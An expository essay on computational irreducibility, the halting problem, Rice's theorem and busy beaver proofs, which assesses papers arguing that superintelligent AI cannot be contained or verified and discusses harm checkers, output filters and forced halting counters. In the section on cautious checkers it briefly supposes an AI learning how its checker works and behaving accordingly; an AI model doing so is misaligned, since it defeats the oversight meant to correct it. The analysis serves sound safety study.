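# Computational irreducibility and the limits of predicting a program other than by running it

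## What counts as predicting a program without running it

A computation is irreducible if reaching its nth step takes about as much work as going through all the steps before it. The idea comes from the theory of computation, and people now also apply it to weather, legal systems and AI. Whether a given program is irreducible depends a good deal on what someone wants to know about it and how they count the work.

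### Programs, states and runs

A program is a finite list of instructions. While a computer carries out a program, the computer's state at any moment is everything the next instruction could depend on, which means the contents of memory and the current place in the list. A step leads from one state to the next. A run is one execution from a fixed start, with fixed inputs and any random numbers also fixed. The random numbers must be fixed because otherwise a program that uses them could behave differently from the same start and inputs. The sequence of states in a run is its trajectory.

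Theorists usually reason about the Turing machine, a simple kind of computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a handful of internal modes. Each rule says what the machine does when it reads a given symbol in a given mode: which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which mode to switch to. The machine's state consists of the tape, the head's position and the mode. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has two modes and starts on a blank tape. In mode 1 it writes 0, moves right and switches to mode 2; in mode 2 it writes 1, moves right and switches back. After five steps the tape reads 01010. Because the machine writes 1 on every even-numbered square, we know without running it that it will write 1 on the millionth. This reasoning is a shortcut, meaning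 a method that answers a question about a run with substantially less work, or in less time, than the run itself takes.

Turing also designed a universal machine, which can carry out any other machine's computation. One region of its tape holds the other machine's rules in coded form, and a second region holds that machine's states so far. The universal machine looks up the rule that fits the latest state, writes out the next state, and repeats. Ordinary laptops are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. Writing out another machine's states one by one is still running that machine, whatever hardware is used, so a faithful simulation does not count as predicting it.

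### Two small programs

A program that starts from zero and adds 1, then 2, then 3, and so on up to n performs a million additions when n = 1,000,000 and arrives at 500,000,500,000. The formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same total with one addition, one multiplication and one halving. (If the numbers from 1 to n are written in a row and again backwards underneath, each of the n columns adds up to n+1, and the two rows together count every number twice.) The formula also gives every intermediate total, so anyone can find the total at any step without running the steps before it.

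The other program takes a positive whole number and repeatedly applies one rule, halving the number if it is even and tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. Starting from 26, it produces 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, reaching 1 in ten steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Starting from 28, it takes 18 steps. The Collatz conjecture holds that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Nobody has proved it, and nobody knows a formula that gives the value at a given step from the starting number and the step number.

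Some programs can be predicted in fewer steps than running them takes. Angeltveit (2026), in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture for all n<2^N*, merges each tripling with the halving that must follow it, and then uses the old observation that the last k binary digits of a number fix the pattern of its next k steps. The numbers 3 and 11 have the same last three binary digits, so both go odd, odd, even: 3 → 5 → 8 → 4 and 11 → 17 → 26 → 13. The second result can be calculated from the first. Since 11 is 3 plus one 8, and two of the three steps were triplings, the result is larger by 3², and 4 + 9 = 13. With a table of such results for every 16-digit ending, Angeltveit's program jumps 16 steps at a time. That table needs 2¹⁶ = 65,536 entries, but a table for jumps of 32 steps would need over four billion, which keeps the jumps short. At 16 steps per jump, a run of a million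 steps still takes 62,500 jumps.

Wolfram (2003), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, contrasts irreducible systems with the Earth's orbit. To find where the Earth will be in a million years, we can put a number into a formula instead of following a million orbits. For an irreducible system, no method is more efficient than carrying out each step. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, prefers to say that the only way to know step n is to go through the n−1 steps before it, because "there is no formula" means little until someone says which operations a formula may use. Even Zwirn's wording has to be loosened slightly, since a method that goes through nearly the same steps in a slightly different form should not count as a shortcut.

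### Counting the cost

The total work of a computation is the number of basic steps it performs, and its memory is the number of tape squares or storage cells it uses. Sequential time is the number of steps that must follow one another however many processors share the job. It can be much smaller than the total work. Angeltveit checked every Collatz start up to 2⁵⁰ in 176 minutes on one processor core, and in 166 seconds on a graphics card with 3,584 cores. The job splits well because most of the checks are independent of one another. There is no obvious way to split a single run from 27, because each number depends on the one before.

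The growth of running time with input size is usually what matters. When the input doubles, a running time that grows as n doubles, and one that grows as n² quadruples. A running time that grows as 2ⁿ doubles each time the input grows by a single unit. One that grows as log n rises only by a fixed amount when the input doubles. For example, finding a name in an alphabetical list by repeated halving takes about 20 looks for a million names and 21 for two million. *Basic Mathematics*, an introductory text on algorithms, describes the effect of using a computer twice as fast. If the old machine could handle problems of size n in a given time, the new one handles 2n when running time grows as n, 1.4n when it grows as n², and n+1 when it grows as 2ⁿ. Computer scientists write O(n²) for a running time that grows no faster than n², up to a constant factor. The 16-step table changes only the constant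 factor.

When a program's input is a number, the input's size is its count of digits, so a short input can stand for an enormous number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of a number with 60 binary digits, which is already larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Trying every smaller number as a possible divisor is therefore hopeless for long inputs, but Euclid's method for finding whether two numbers share a divisor needs at most about 2,000 divisions for numbers of 400 decimal digits. Likewise, if n is 1 followed by twenty zeros, the adding loop would take over 3,000 years on a computer doing a billion additions a second, while the formula would take almost no time.

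### Four different questions

Current AI systems are programs too. A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. A loop around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Producing a reply is therefore a run of a program, and so is the longer activity of an AI agent, a model that also acts through other software.

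People who disagree about whether such a program is predictable are often asking different things.

| What someone wants to know | Of the Collatz program | Of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state at step n of one known run | Which number comes 50 steps after 27? | What will the 500th token of this reply be? |
| A yes-or-no fact about one run | Does the run from 27 ever land on 9,000? | Will this agent ever delete a file during this task? |
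| A fact about all inputs | Does every start reach 1? | Does any prompt at all get dangerous instructions out of the model? |
| An average or probability over inputs | How many steps does a start of ten digits typically take? | How often do users get a false answer? |

Running the program long enough always gives the exact state, so the only issue there is how much computation it takes. A run will also show that an event happens, if it does. But if the event never happens and the run has no end, running the program can't establish that. Some questions of this type are undecidable, meaning that no single program answers them correctly in every case. Yet a particular case can be far easier to settle than the exact state. For example, the run from 27 goes past 9,000 but never lands on it. Tripling a number and adding 1 never gives a multiple of 3, and halving cannot create one. Since the run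 from 27 begins with a tripling, no later number in it is a multiple of 3, as 9,000 is.

Running a program cannot prove a claim about infinitely many inputs. Angeltveit reports that others have checked the Collatz conjecture for every start below 2⁷¹, and thinks the new algorithm could reach 2⁷⁷ with similar resources. He still judges a proof out of reach with current techniques. Some general facts about the program are easy to prove, however. Every number of the form 4a+1 greater than 1 becomes 3a+1, which is smaller, after two of the merged steps. This shows that a quarter of all whole numbers, apart from 1, fall below their starting value, without running the program on any of them.

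An average over many inputs can be estimated in two ways. One is to run the program on a random sample of inputs and take the mean. *Numerical verification of the Collatz conjecture for billion digit random numbers* (2025) did this with starting numbers of up to ten billion digits and collected statistics on the steps they took. The other is to reason from the rule. Each tripling is followed by two halvings on average, so three steps shrink the number to about three quarters of its size, and a starting number n should reach 1 in roughly 10.43 times the natural logarithm of n steps. This estimate treats the run as random, so it is not a proof. But in September 2026 Lech Mazur proved, in a computer-checked result on the mathematics site ProofAtlas, that at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 within 10.46 times that logarithm. For numbers around 27, that limit is about 34 steps.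 The run from 26 finishes well within it, but the run from 27 takes more than three times as many steps, so an average can be a poor guide to a single case.

In the best-known example, from physics, the molecules in a room move in extremely complicated ways, but their pressure, volume and temperature obey a one-line law. Replacing a detailed description with a simpler one that follows its own rule is called coarse-graining. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) concludes from this example that irreducibility is "not absolute" and reflects a failure to find the right variables. That seems too strong, because the gas law gives the pressure but doesn't predict where one molecule will be in an hour. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026), a work on the regulation of quantum technology, more carefully says that an irreducible evolution can still have some predictable aggregate quantities.

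The people who oversee an AI system need different answers at different times. Before release, they mostly estimate averages by sampling test prompts, though they would often like to know that no prompt ever leads to a disaster. While an agent is working, they want to know whether a particular event will happen in the current run, and they need the answer before it does. After an accident, they want the system's exact states, which they can get by rerunning it if someone kept the inputs and random draws. Hardly any overseer needs to know the 500th token in advance. So even a proof that a model's exact trajectory can't be computed faster than by running the model would leave most of their questions open.

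### Hard cases, and shortcuts nobody has found

Theorists normally measure a problem by its worst case, the largest number of steps that any input of a given size requires. Collatz runs vary widely in length. Among starting numbers below a million, 837,799 has the longest run, at 524 steps, while 524,288 (2^19) needs only 19. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of jigsaw puzzles, some of which are easy because the picture is obvious, while a blank or misleading picture can force a search through all the pieces. A worst-case theorem guarantees only that some hard inputs exist, and a user may never meet one. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* records a common observation that the worst case is often the more reliable measure of difficulty, unless fairly specific assumptions hold. The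 worst case also matters for AI systems because an attacker can choose the input.

"No shortcut is known" is a much weaker statement than "no shortcut exists". For several hundred years, mathematicians have looked for a fast way to split large numbers into their prime factors, but they have neither found one nor proved that none exists.

Occasionally a proof rules out a fast shortcut, as happened with the permanent. The permanent of a square grid of numbers with n rows is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing an entry from every row so that no two share a column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. For a 2-by-2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. A grid of 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion selections, yet a textbook method finds its determinant in a few thousand operations. Nobody had a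 comparable method for the permanent, and until November 2026 nobody could rule one out. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic then released a proof and OpenAI released another later the same day. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the long-running blog Computational Complexity, reports that Anthropic's proof shows that any calculation of the permanent built from additions and multiplications needs at least 2 to the power c·(log n)^(4/3) operations, for some constant c, which grows faster than any fixed power of n.

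Aaronson notes that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, vastly more than the proven minimum, so a large improvement is still possible. The theorem covers only methods that add and multiply. An ordinary program can also inspect digits and branch on them, and it is still unknown whether such a program could compute the permanent quickly.

No theorem of even this limited kind exists for the Collatz program. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) suggests that the program's runs may be irreducible, after 29 lines of attack failed to prove the Collatz conjecture. The paper leaves this as a conjecture, because a problem that is hard for known methods may not be hard for all methods. John Conway showed in 1972 that generalized versions of the Collatz rule can imitate any Turing machine, but his result does not apply to the ordinary rule, which is one fixed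 case. Zwirn wrote more broadly in 2023 that proving even one function irreducible, in the strict sense, was still an open mathematical problem.

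## The halting problem and the argument that AI cannot be contained

Nobody has proved that the Collatz program lacks a shortcut, but a broader problem is known to be unsolvable. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case, and Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent result. Several papers use the theorem to argue that people cannot reliably contain a very capable AI system, because they would have to predict what it will do. The theorem rules out less than some of these papers conclude.

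### Turing's argument

Suppose someone has written a halting predictor, a program that takes the text of any program and an input, always finishes, and correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs forever". A program's text is a string of symbols, so it can be used as an input, even to the same program.

Anyone with this predictor could easily write another program, which we can call Contrary. It takes the text of a program P and does the following:

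1. It runs the predictor on P, with P's own text as the input.
2. If the predictor outputs "stops", Contrary enters an endless loop.
3. If the predictor outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.

Now run Contrary on its own text. In step 1 the predictor has to forecast this very run. If it outputs "stops", Contrary loops forever. If it outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. The predictor is wrong either way, so a perfect predictor cannot exist. (This is the textbook form of the argument. Turing himself asked whether a machine would go on printing digits forever.)

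Every predictor fails on some program, but a different predictor can get that program right. A cautious predictor is never wrong but sometimes runs forever without answering. It cannot answer whether Contrary stops when run on its own text, because either answer would be wrong. Contrary therefore waits in step 1 forever, so we have proved that this run never stops. Someone could add that proof to a second predictor, which would then get this case right but fail on a Contrary of its own. For any single run, either a program that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs forever" gives the right answer. Undecidability arises only when one program has to cover infinitely many cases.

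The halting problem concerns what a program does over an unlimited number of steps, so it also differs from irreducibility, which concerns how much computation it takes to reach a given step. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) conflates the two when it concludes from Turing's theorem that machines are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". But a computer can use the formula n(n+1)/2 to predict the result of a loop that adds the integers from 1 to n without running the loop.

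### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that many questions about programs besides halting are undecidable. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that a solution to the new problem would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints the letter X. To find out whether a machine M halts on an input i, one could write a program that runs M on i with all printing switched off and then prints X. This program prints X exactly when M halts on i, because it reaches its last line only if M finishes. Running the checker on it would therefore reveal whether M halts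 on i, which no program can do for every M and i.

The same construction works for other properties. Given any program that has the property, we can write a new one that first runs M on i and then behaves like the original program. If M never halts, the new program never outputs anything. If a program without any output lacks the property, the new program has it exactly when M halts on i, which completes the proof. If a program without any output has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

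Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, give simple-looking examples of questions the theorem covers, such as whether a machine accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should, or whether two machines halt on the same inputs. They also say that no general test could determine whether a program is superintelligent, so people might not know when such a machine had arrived. They state the theorem for any property of a Turing machine, which is too broad, because some properties, such as the number of rules a machine has, can be found by counting.

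### A checker for harm

The 2021 journal paper by Alfonseca and colleagues is the best-known attempt to apply these theorems to AI. They use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. They assume that someone has already defined harm in a precise programming language, and ask whether anyone could then guarantee containment.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" describes the AI as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as input. Containing the AI requires two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE and allows it if Harm returns FALSE.

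To show that Harm cannot exist, the authors construct a program, HaltHarm, that takes a Turing machine T and an input I. It first runs T on I, which harms nobody because a Turing machine only writes on its tape. It then calls HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people and finishes in finite time. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I, so applying Harm to it would solve the halting problem. The proof is correct and is Rice's reduction with harm in place of the letter X.

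One objection is that overseers need to check only one particular AI, not all programs. The paper partly answers this by assuming that a superintelligent R can simulate any Turing machine, that the input D it receives from the world may include any program, and that R can perform at least one harmful operation. Then even with R fixed, the number of possible inputs is infinite, and predicting what R does with each of them can be as hard as the halting problem. A general-purpose agent that runs any code it encounters at least roughly fits these assumptions.

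The paper also claims that a harm checker would have to simulate R's run in isolation. Its proof does not need this claim, which is false as a general statement. For example, the proof that the Collatz run from 27 never includes 9,000 used one fact about multiples of 3 and no simulation.

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues extend the halting argument to groups of AI agents. They conclude that perfect alignment, meaning AI that always acts in line with human values, is "mathematically unattainable" for sufficiently general systems. They recommend running many agents with different aims, so that none can dominate. Their experiments, in which chatbots argued through ten ethical debates, are relevant to that recommendation but can't confirm or refute the theorem behind it.

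### Systems that have to stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) start from the same theorems and propose a way to build AI. They assume a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns True if the output is acceptable. A model counts as aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input.

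No verifier can decide this for arbitrary models, and their informal proof is a version of Contrary. A model contains a copy of the verifier and a copy of its own code. It runs the verifier on itself, gives an unacceptable output if the verifier has passed it, and gives an acceptable one if the verifier has failed it. (Programs can obtain their own code. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine.)

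Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary". Developers choose which models to build, and they can start from components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many models guaranteed to have the property, even though no verifier could decide for every possible model whether it does.

A single pass through an ordinary neural network fits this scheme because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finishes. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and someone could in principle run the network on all of them and apply the judge each time. Alignment in this narrow sense is therefore decidable. The paper acknowledges that checking every input is infeasible in practice. An 80-bit input, about ten characters of plain text, already has more than a million billion billion possible values.

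They prefer a filter, in which a judge examines each output before release. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a fixed one that the judge is known to accept. This works for any model that halts. Nobody has to predict the output, because the model runs before the judge examines it, but writing the judge is the main difficulty.

Loops can undo the guarantee. A language model finishes its reply when it picks a special token that marks the end of the text. Nothing ensures that it ever will, so developers cap the number of tokens. An agent puts another loop around the model. If that loop can go on forever, there may never be a final output to judge, and approving each individual output doesn't amount to approving the whole activity. Melo and colleagues therefore propose that every such system should contain a counter, or an equivalent mechanism, that forces it into a final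 state after a fixed number of steps. No later input can bring it out of that state. They also suggest training systems with a penalty for running too long that outweighs any possible reward. This gives the system an incentive to stop but, unlike a counter, doesn't force it to.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests a limit of around 2^80 steps and about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. At a billion steps a second, 2^80 steps would take 38 million years.

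The 2025 paper states clearly that a system whose alignment is decidable need not be aligned. Even so, "resolve" in its title is a strong word for what the counter achieves. The counter lets a general method answer a question that no general method could answer before, but only with an absurd amount of computation. Whether a time limit also makes it possible to answer the question with less is a separate problem. A system can also do a great deal of harm before its counter runs out.

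Real computers have finite memory, so whether their programs halt can be decided in principle, but the check can take far too long to help an overseer. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so with fixed inputs it must either stop or repeat itself within 2^M steps. Melo and colleagues reply to the finite-memory objection that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one, checking the larger one takes a larger one still, and so on. However, two copies of the computer are nearly enough. If both start together and one runs at twice the speed of the other, they will at some point be in the same state if the run ever repeats itself. But this can take on the order of 2^M steps. A laptop with eight gigabytes of memory has about 69 billion bits, and 2 to the power 69 billion steps is far beyond anything physically possible.

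### Checkers that reject too much

The impossibility proofs concern a checker that always finishes, never passes a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one. A checker becomes possible if it is allowed to reject harmless programs. One that rejects everything, for instance, never passes a harmful program. Useful checkers reject some harmless programs but pass others.

Programmers rely on such checkers every day. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can carry out. In many languages it also assigns a type, such as "number" or "text", to every piece of data. It follows the types through the code without running it, and rejects any program in which an instruction might multiply a number by a piece of text. It also rejects a program whose only such mistake is in a branch that would never be reached, even though that program would have run without trouble. Programmers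 accept these false alarms and rewrite the code.

Control, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, must allow every harmless run, so it cannot reject a program just to be safe. A more cautious controller could handle HaltHarm easily by rejecting any program that contains a call to HarmHumans, whether or not T ever halts.

Caution also helps with a program that can simulate every Turing machine. Web browsers run whatever code a page contains, and nobody can say in general what that code will do. But the browser gives the code no instruction for reading the user's private files. Attackers do get past such barriers, but they do so by exploiting mistakes in how people built them, not because of Turing's theorem. So even when it is undecidable what a system will do with a given input, we may be able to prove that it never does some particular thing on any input.

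Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They grant that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, works in safety-critical applications such as train scheduling. They reply that it is available only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. A superintelligence would be written in a universal language, have powerful sensors, and take the whole state of the world as its input. People want such machines for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, and Alfonseca and colleagues think these problems rule out the restrictions that verification needs.

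This reply has some merit, because a cautious checker isn't much help if it rejects every system anyone would want to use. Contrary also looks less artificial when the program being checked is an AI that might find out how its checker works and behave accordingly. But the reply depends on a prediction about which systems people will manage to verify, and that prediction doesn't follow from computability theory. Infinitely many programs in a universal language have properties that are easy to prove. The main obstacles today are that nobody has a precise definition of harm and that current methods can prove very little about a network with billions of weights. Both would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

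The paper also acknowledges that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none of them will start a nuclear war. It expresses doubt that this confidence should extend to a superintelligence. That doubt seems reasonable, but it doesn't depend on Turing's theorem.

### Settling every five-state machine

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty of prediction with the Busy Beaver game, which Tibor Radó invented in 1962. Players choose a number of states, which are a Turing machine's internal modes, and look for the machine with that many states that runs longest before halting when started on a blank tape. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes in this game, for machines whose tape squares each hold either 0 or 1.

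No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for machines started on a blank tape, because it could run a machine for S(n) steps, and a machine that hasn't halted by then never will. Some individual values can still be proved, and earlier researchers had shown that S(1) to S(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could prove that this was the longest run of any five-state machine that halts. About 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper. They reasoned that a superintelligence must be harder to inspect than these tiny machines.

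All of those machines now have proofs. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) shows that S(5) is 47,176,870. Hundreds of people collaborated on the work online, most of them without academic posts. A contributor known only as mxdys completed the proof in 2024 in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Coq is itself built for checkability, since it accepts only functions that it can verify will always terminate.

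There are almost 17 trillion ways to write the rules of a five-state machine. To reduce that number, the proof starts with a machine that has no rules and adds one only when a run needs it. If a machine loops forever using only its first rule, the other nine make no difference, so the proof covers every way of filling them in at once. It also skips machines that differ only in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, and the proof determines whether each one halts.

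| How the proof settles the machine | Machines that never halt | Machines that halt |
|---|---|---|
| Short run, with a search for a loop | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Closed set based on short strings of symbols | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Other closed-set methods | 6,617 | 0 |
| Long run, up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proof | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
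| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

Running a machine is not enough to show that it never halts, so each of the 133 million non-halting machines needed a proof. The collaboration wrote programs called deciders to find most of these proofs automatically. A decider always finishes and outputs "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Deciders are consistent with Turing's theorem because they can answer "unknown".

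The loop decider settled 95% of the non-halting machines. It runs a machine for a limited number of steps and records the mode, the symbol read and the head's position at each step. Then it looks for a series of modes and symbols that occurs twice in a row. If the head is in the same place at the start of both occurrences, the machine is in a loop. If the head has moved and each occurrence starts at the farthest square it has yet reached on one side, the machine is repeating the same moves on fresh tape farther out. Blanchard and colleagues prove that in both cases the repetition must go on forever, so a short run that shows either pattern is enough to establish that the machine never halts.

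The closed-set deciders depend on finding a set of states (in the full sense, including the tape and the head's position) that includes the starting state but no state in which the machine halts. One step from any state in the set must also lead to a state in the set. If such a set exists, the machine can never leave it and so never halts.

The two-mode machine from the previous section, which writes 0 and 1 alternately as it moves right, gives a simple example. Suppose we add a rule that it halts if it ever reads a 1. The machine starts in a state where the head's square and every square to its right are blank. Each step leaves it in another such state, because it writes a symbol and then moves right. The machine never reads a 1 in any of these states, so it never halts. The set of these states is easy to describe because it includes countless tapes that the machine never produces. The Collatz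 argument about 9,000 has the same form, with the numbers that are not multiples of 3 as the closed set. Computer scientists call the general technique abstract interpretation, and people also use it to check ordinary software.

The deciders left thirteen machines unresolved. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proves that another of the thirteen never halts, and the Coq version of that proof is almost 7,000 lines long. Checking the complete proof for all 181 million machines takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

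Experts have been too pessimistic about finding busy beaver values more than once. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady published a solution twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value, but it has since been proved. So the machines that Alfonseca and colleagues cited no longer support their case. Nobody has yet proved the value for six states.

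### Antihydra and other machines that resist

Whether a larger machine halts can depend on an unsolved problem in mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. The machine works through these even numbers and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. A 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, is false.

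A given set of axioms cannot always settle whether a particular program halts. For example, a 748-state Turing machine searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and halts if it finds one. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. So if the theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but no proof within the theory can show that it does.

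A stronger set of axioms can sometimes settle whether a machine halts. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, relays news of a 192-state machine that halts only if a different set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. A contributor to the Busy Beaver project found the machine in November with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw had already proved New Foundations consistent by reasoning from outside it. The machine therefore runs forever, although this cannot be proved within New Foundations.

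People designed these large machines to be difficult, but some machines with only six states are difficult without having been designed that way. The method of adding rules only when needed leaves about 33 billion six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counts 1,303 of them as unsettled as of October 30, 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once. AI systems have contributed to many of the recent solutions. Researchers call several of the remaining machines Cryptids because deciding whether they halt looks like a hard mathematical problem in its own right.

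The best known is Antihydra, which BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reduces to a few lines of code. The program starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. At each step, it adds 2 to the counter if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, then increases the number by half of itself, rounded down. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, and the counter after each is 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11. Antihydra halts if the counter ever reaches −1, which takes more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

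The counter almost certainly never reaches −1. If odd and even numbers came up like fair coin flips, the counter would rise by half a point per step on average. Let P(n) be the chance of ever reaching −1 from a counter value of n. The next value is n−1 or n+2 with equal probability, so P(n) is the average of P(n−1) and P(n+2). The solution that fits is P(n) = x^(n+1), where x = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. Enthusiasts have followed the rule for 2^38 steps, about 275 billion, and the counter now stands above 2^37. On the same assumption, the chance of ever reaching −1 from there is less than 1 in 10 to the power 28 billion.

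But a fixed rule produces the numbers, not a coin, and nobody has proved that it keeps producing enough even ones. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor models of this kind have given a 100% chance of halting for machines that provably never halt. BusyBeaverWiki still lists Antihydra as unsolved, and a proof would probably need new mathematics, since the problem closely resembles the Collatz conjecture. The wiki also links it to Kurt Mahler's long-standing question about the powers of 3/2. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they note, with some humour, that such predictions have been wrong before.

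Antihydra is computationally reducible, however. The Turing machine stores its number as a row of 1s and moves back and forth across them, so its first application of the rule takes 47 steps and its sixth takes 2,713. The number of steps per application grows roughly as the square of the stored number. By the 2^38th application, the machine would have taken a number of steps with more than 90 billion digits. The few lines of code skip nearly all of that work. Greg Kuperberg wrote a still faster version, which relies on the number's last binary digits in the same way as Angeltveit's tables. A computer can find out whether Antihydra halts within its next billion applications of the rule with vastly less work than the machine would need, but it is still unknown whether Antihydra ever halts.

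## Programs with a time limit

Unlike Antihydra, most programs in use run for only a limited time, because someone eventually stops them. Running such a program to its limit shows what it does, so the only question is whether another method can give the answer sooner.

### No shortcut works for every program

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that programs can answer more questions if they have more time. Let f(n) and g(n) be two time limits for inputs of length n, such as n² and n³. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) multiplied by its own logarithm, then there is a yes-or-no question that some program always answers within g(n) steps and that no program always answers within f(n) steps. (The 1965 version needed a wider gap between the two limits. Fred Hennie and Stearns narrowed it to a logarithm a year later.)

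The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument. Suppose a program called Flip takes the n-symbol text of a program P and runs P on that text for n³ steps. If P outputs "yes" in that time, Flip outputs "no". Otherwise Flip outputs "yes", even if P hasn't finished, so Flip always stops, unlike Contrary.

Suppose a program called Quick always gives the same answer as Flip but takes only n² steps. When Flip receives Quick's text, it runs Quick on that text. Quick finishes well within the time limit, so Flip outputs the opposite of Quick's answer. The two programs therefore disagree on this text, so Quick cannot exist.

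A large constant factor can make Flip stop too early. If Quick takes 1,000n² steps and its text has 500 symbols, it needs 250 million steps, but Flip stops after 125 million. However, anyone can lengthen Quick's text by adding lines that do nothing. At 2,000 symbols, Quick needs 4 billion steps, and Flip's limit is 8 billion.

A method that predicted every program much faster than running it would have to predict Flip too, so there is no such method.

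### How much faster is "much faster"

Flip is slower than the programs it runs. It has a fixed number of tapes but must imitate machines with any number of them, and the standard way of doing this takes about log t steps for each step imitated. Flip therefore takes about t log t steps, while the proof only rules out predictors that take t steps or fewer. When t is a trillion, log t is about 40, so a predictor could be nearly 40 times faster than Flip without contradicting the theorem.

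Constant factors don't count in this theory because of the linear speed-up theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in the same paper. For any Turing machine with several tapes and any constant, say 50, another machine does the same job in about a fiftieth of the steps, apart from the time it needs to read the input. The new machine packs a block of neighbouring squares into one by using a larger alphabet. It reads a packed square and its neighbours, then makes in a few steps all the changes that the old machine would have made before leaving that area.

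The speed-up requires a much larger table of rules. A block of 10 binary squares needs an alphabet of 1,024 symbols, and a block of 100 needs 2^100. Angeltveit's tables for the Collatz program involve the same trade-off between speed and table size. On a real processor, whose instructions are fixed, the speed-up soon reaches a limit.

### Which programs are hard

The theorem guarantees only that some programs have no shortcut, and the example constructed in its proof is artificial. It doesn't show that any particular program used in practice is hard to predict. For example, a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n takes n steps, but the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same result without running the loop.

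No theorem of this kind can rule out a fast predictor for a single run with a fixed input. Anyone who has run Flip on one text can write a program that prints the result, and this program "predicts" that run in a single step. A predictor could also hold a table of answers for the first billion texts. But a program is finite and can store only finitely many answers, so the theorem still applies to the longer inputs outside the table. Someone also had to find each stored answer in the first place, and an overseer facing a new run has no stored answer to look up.

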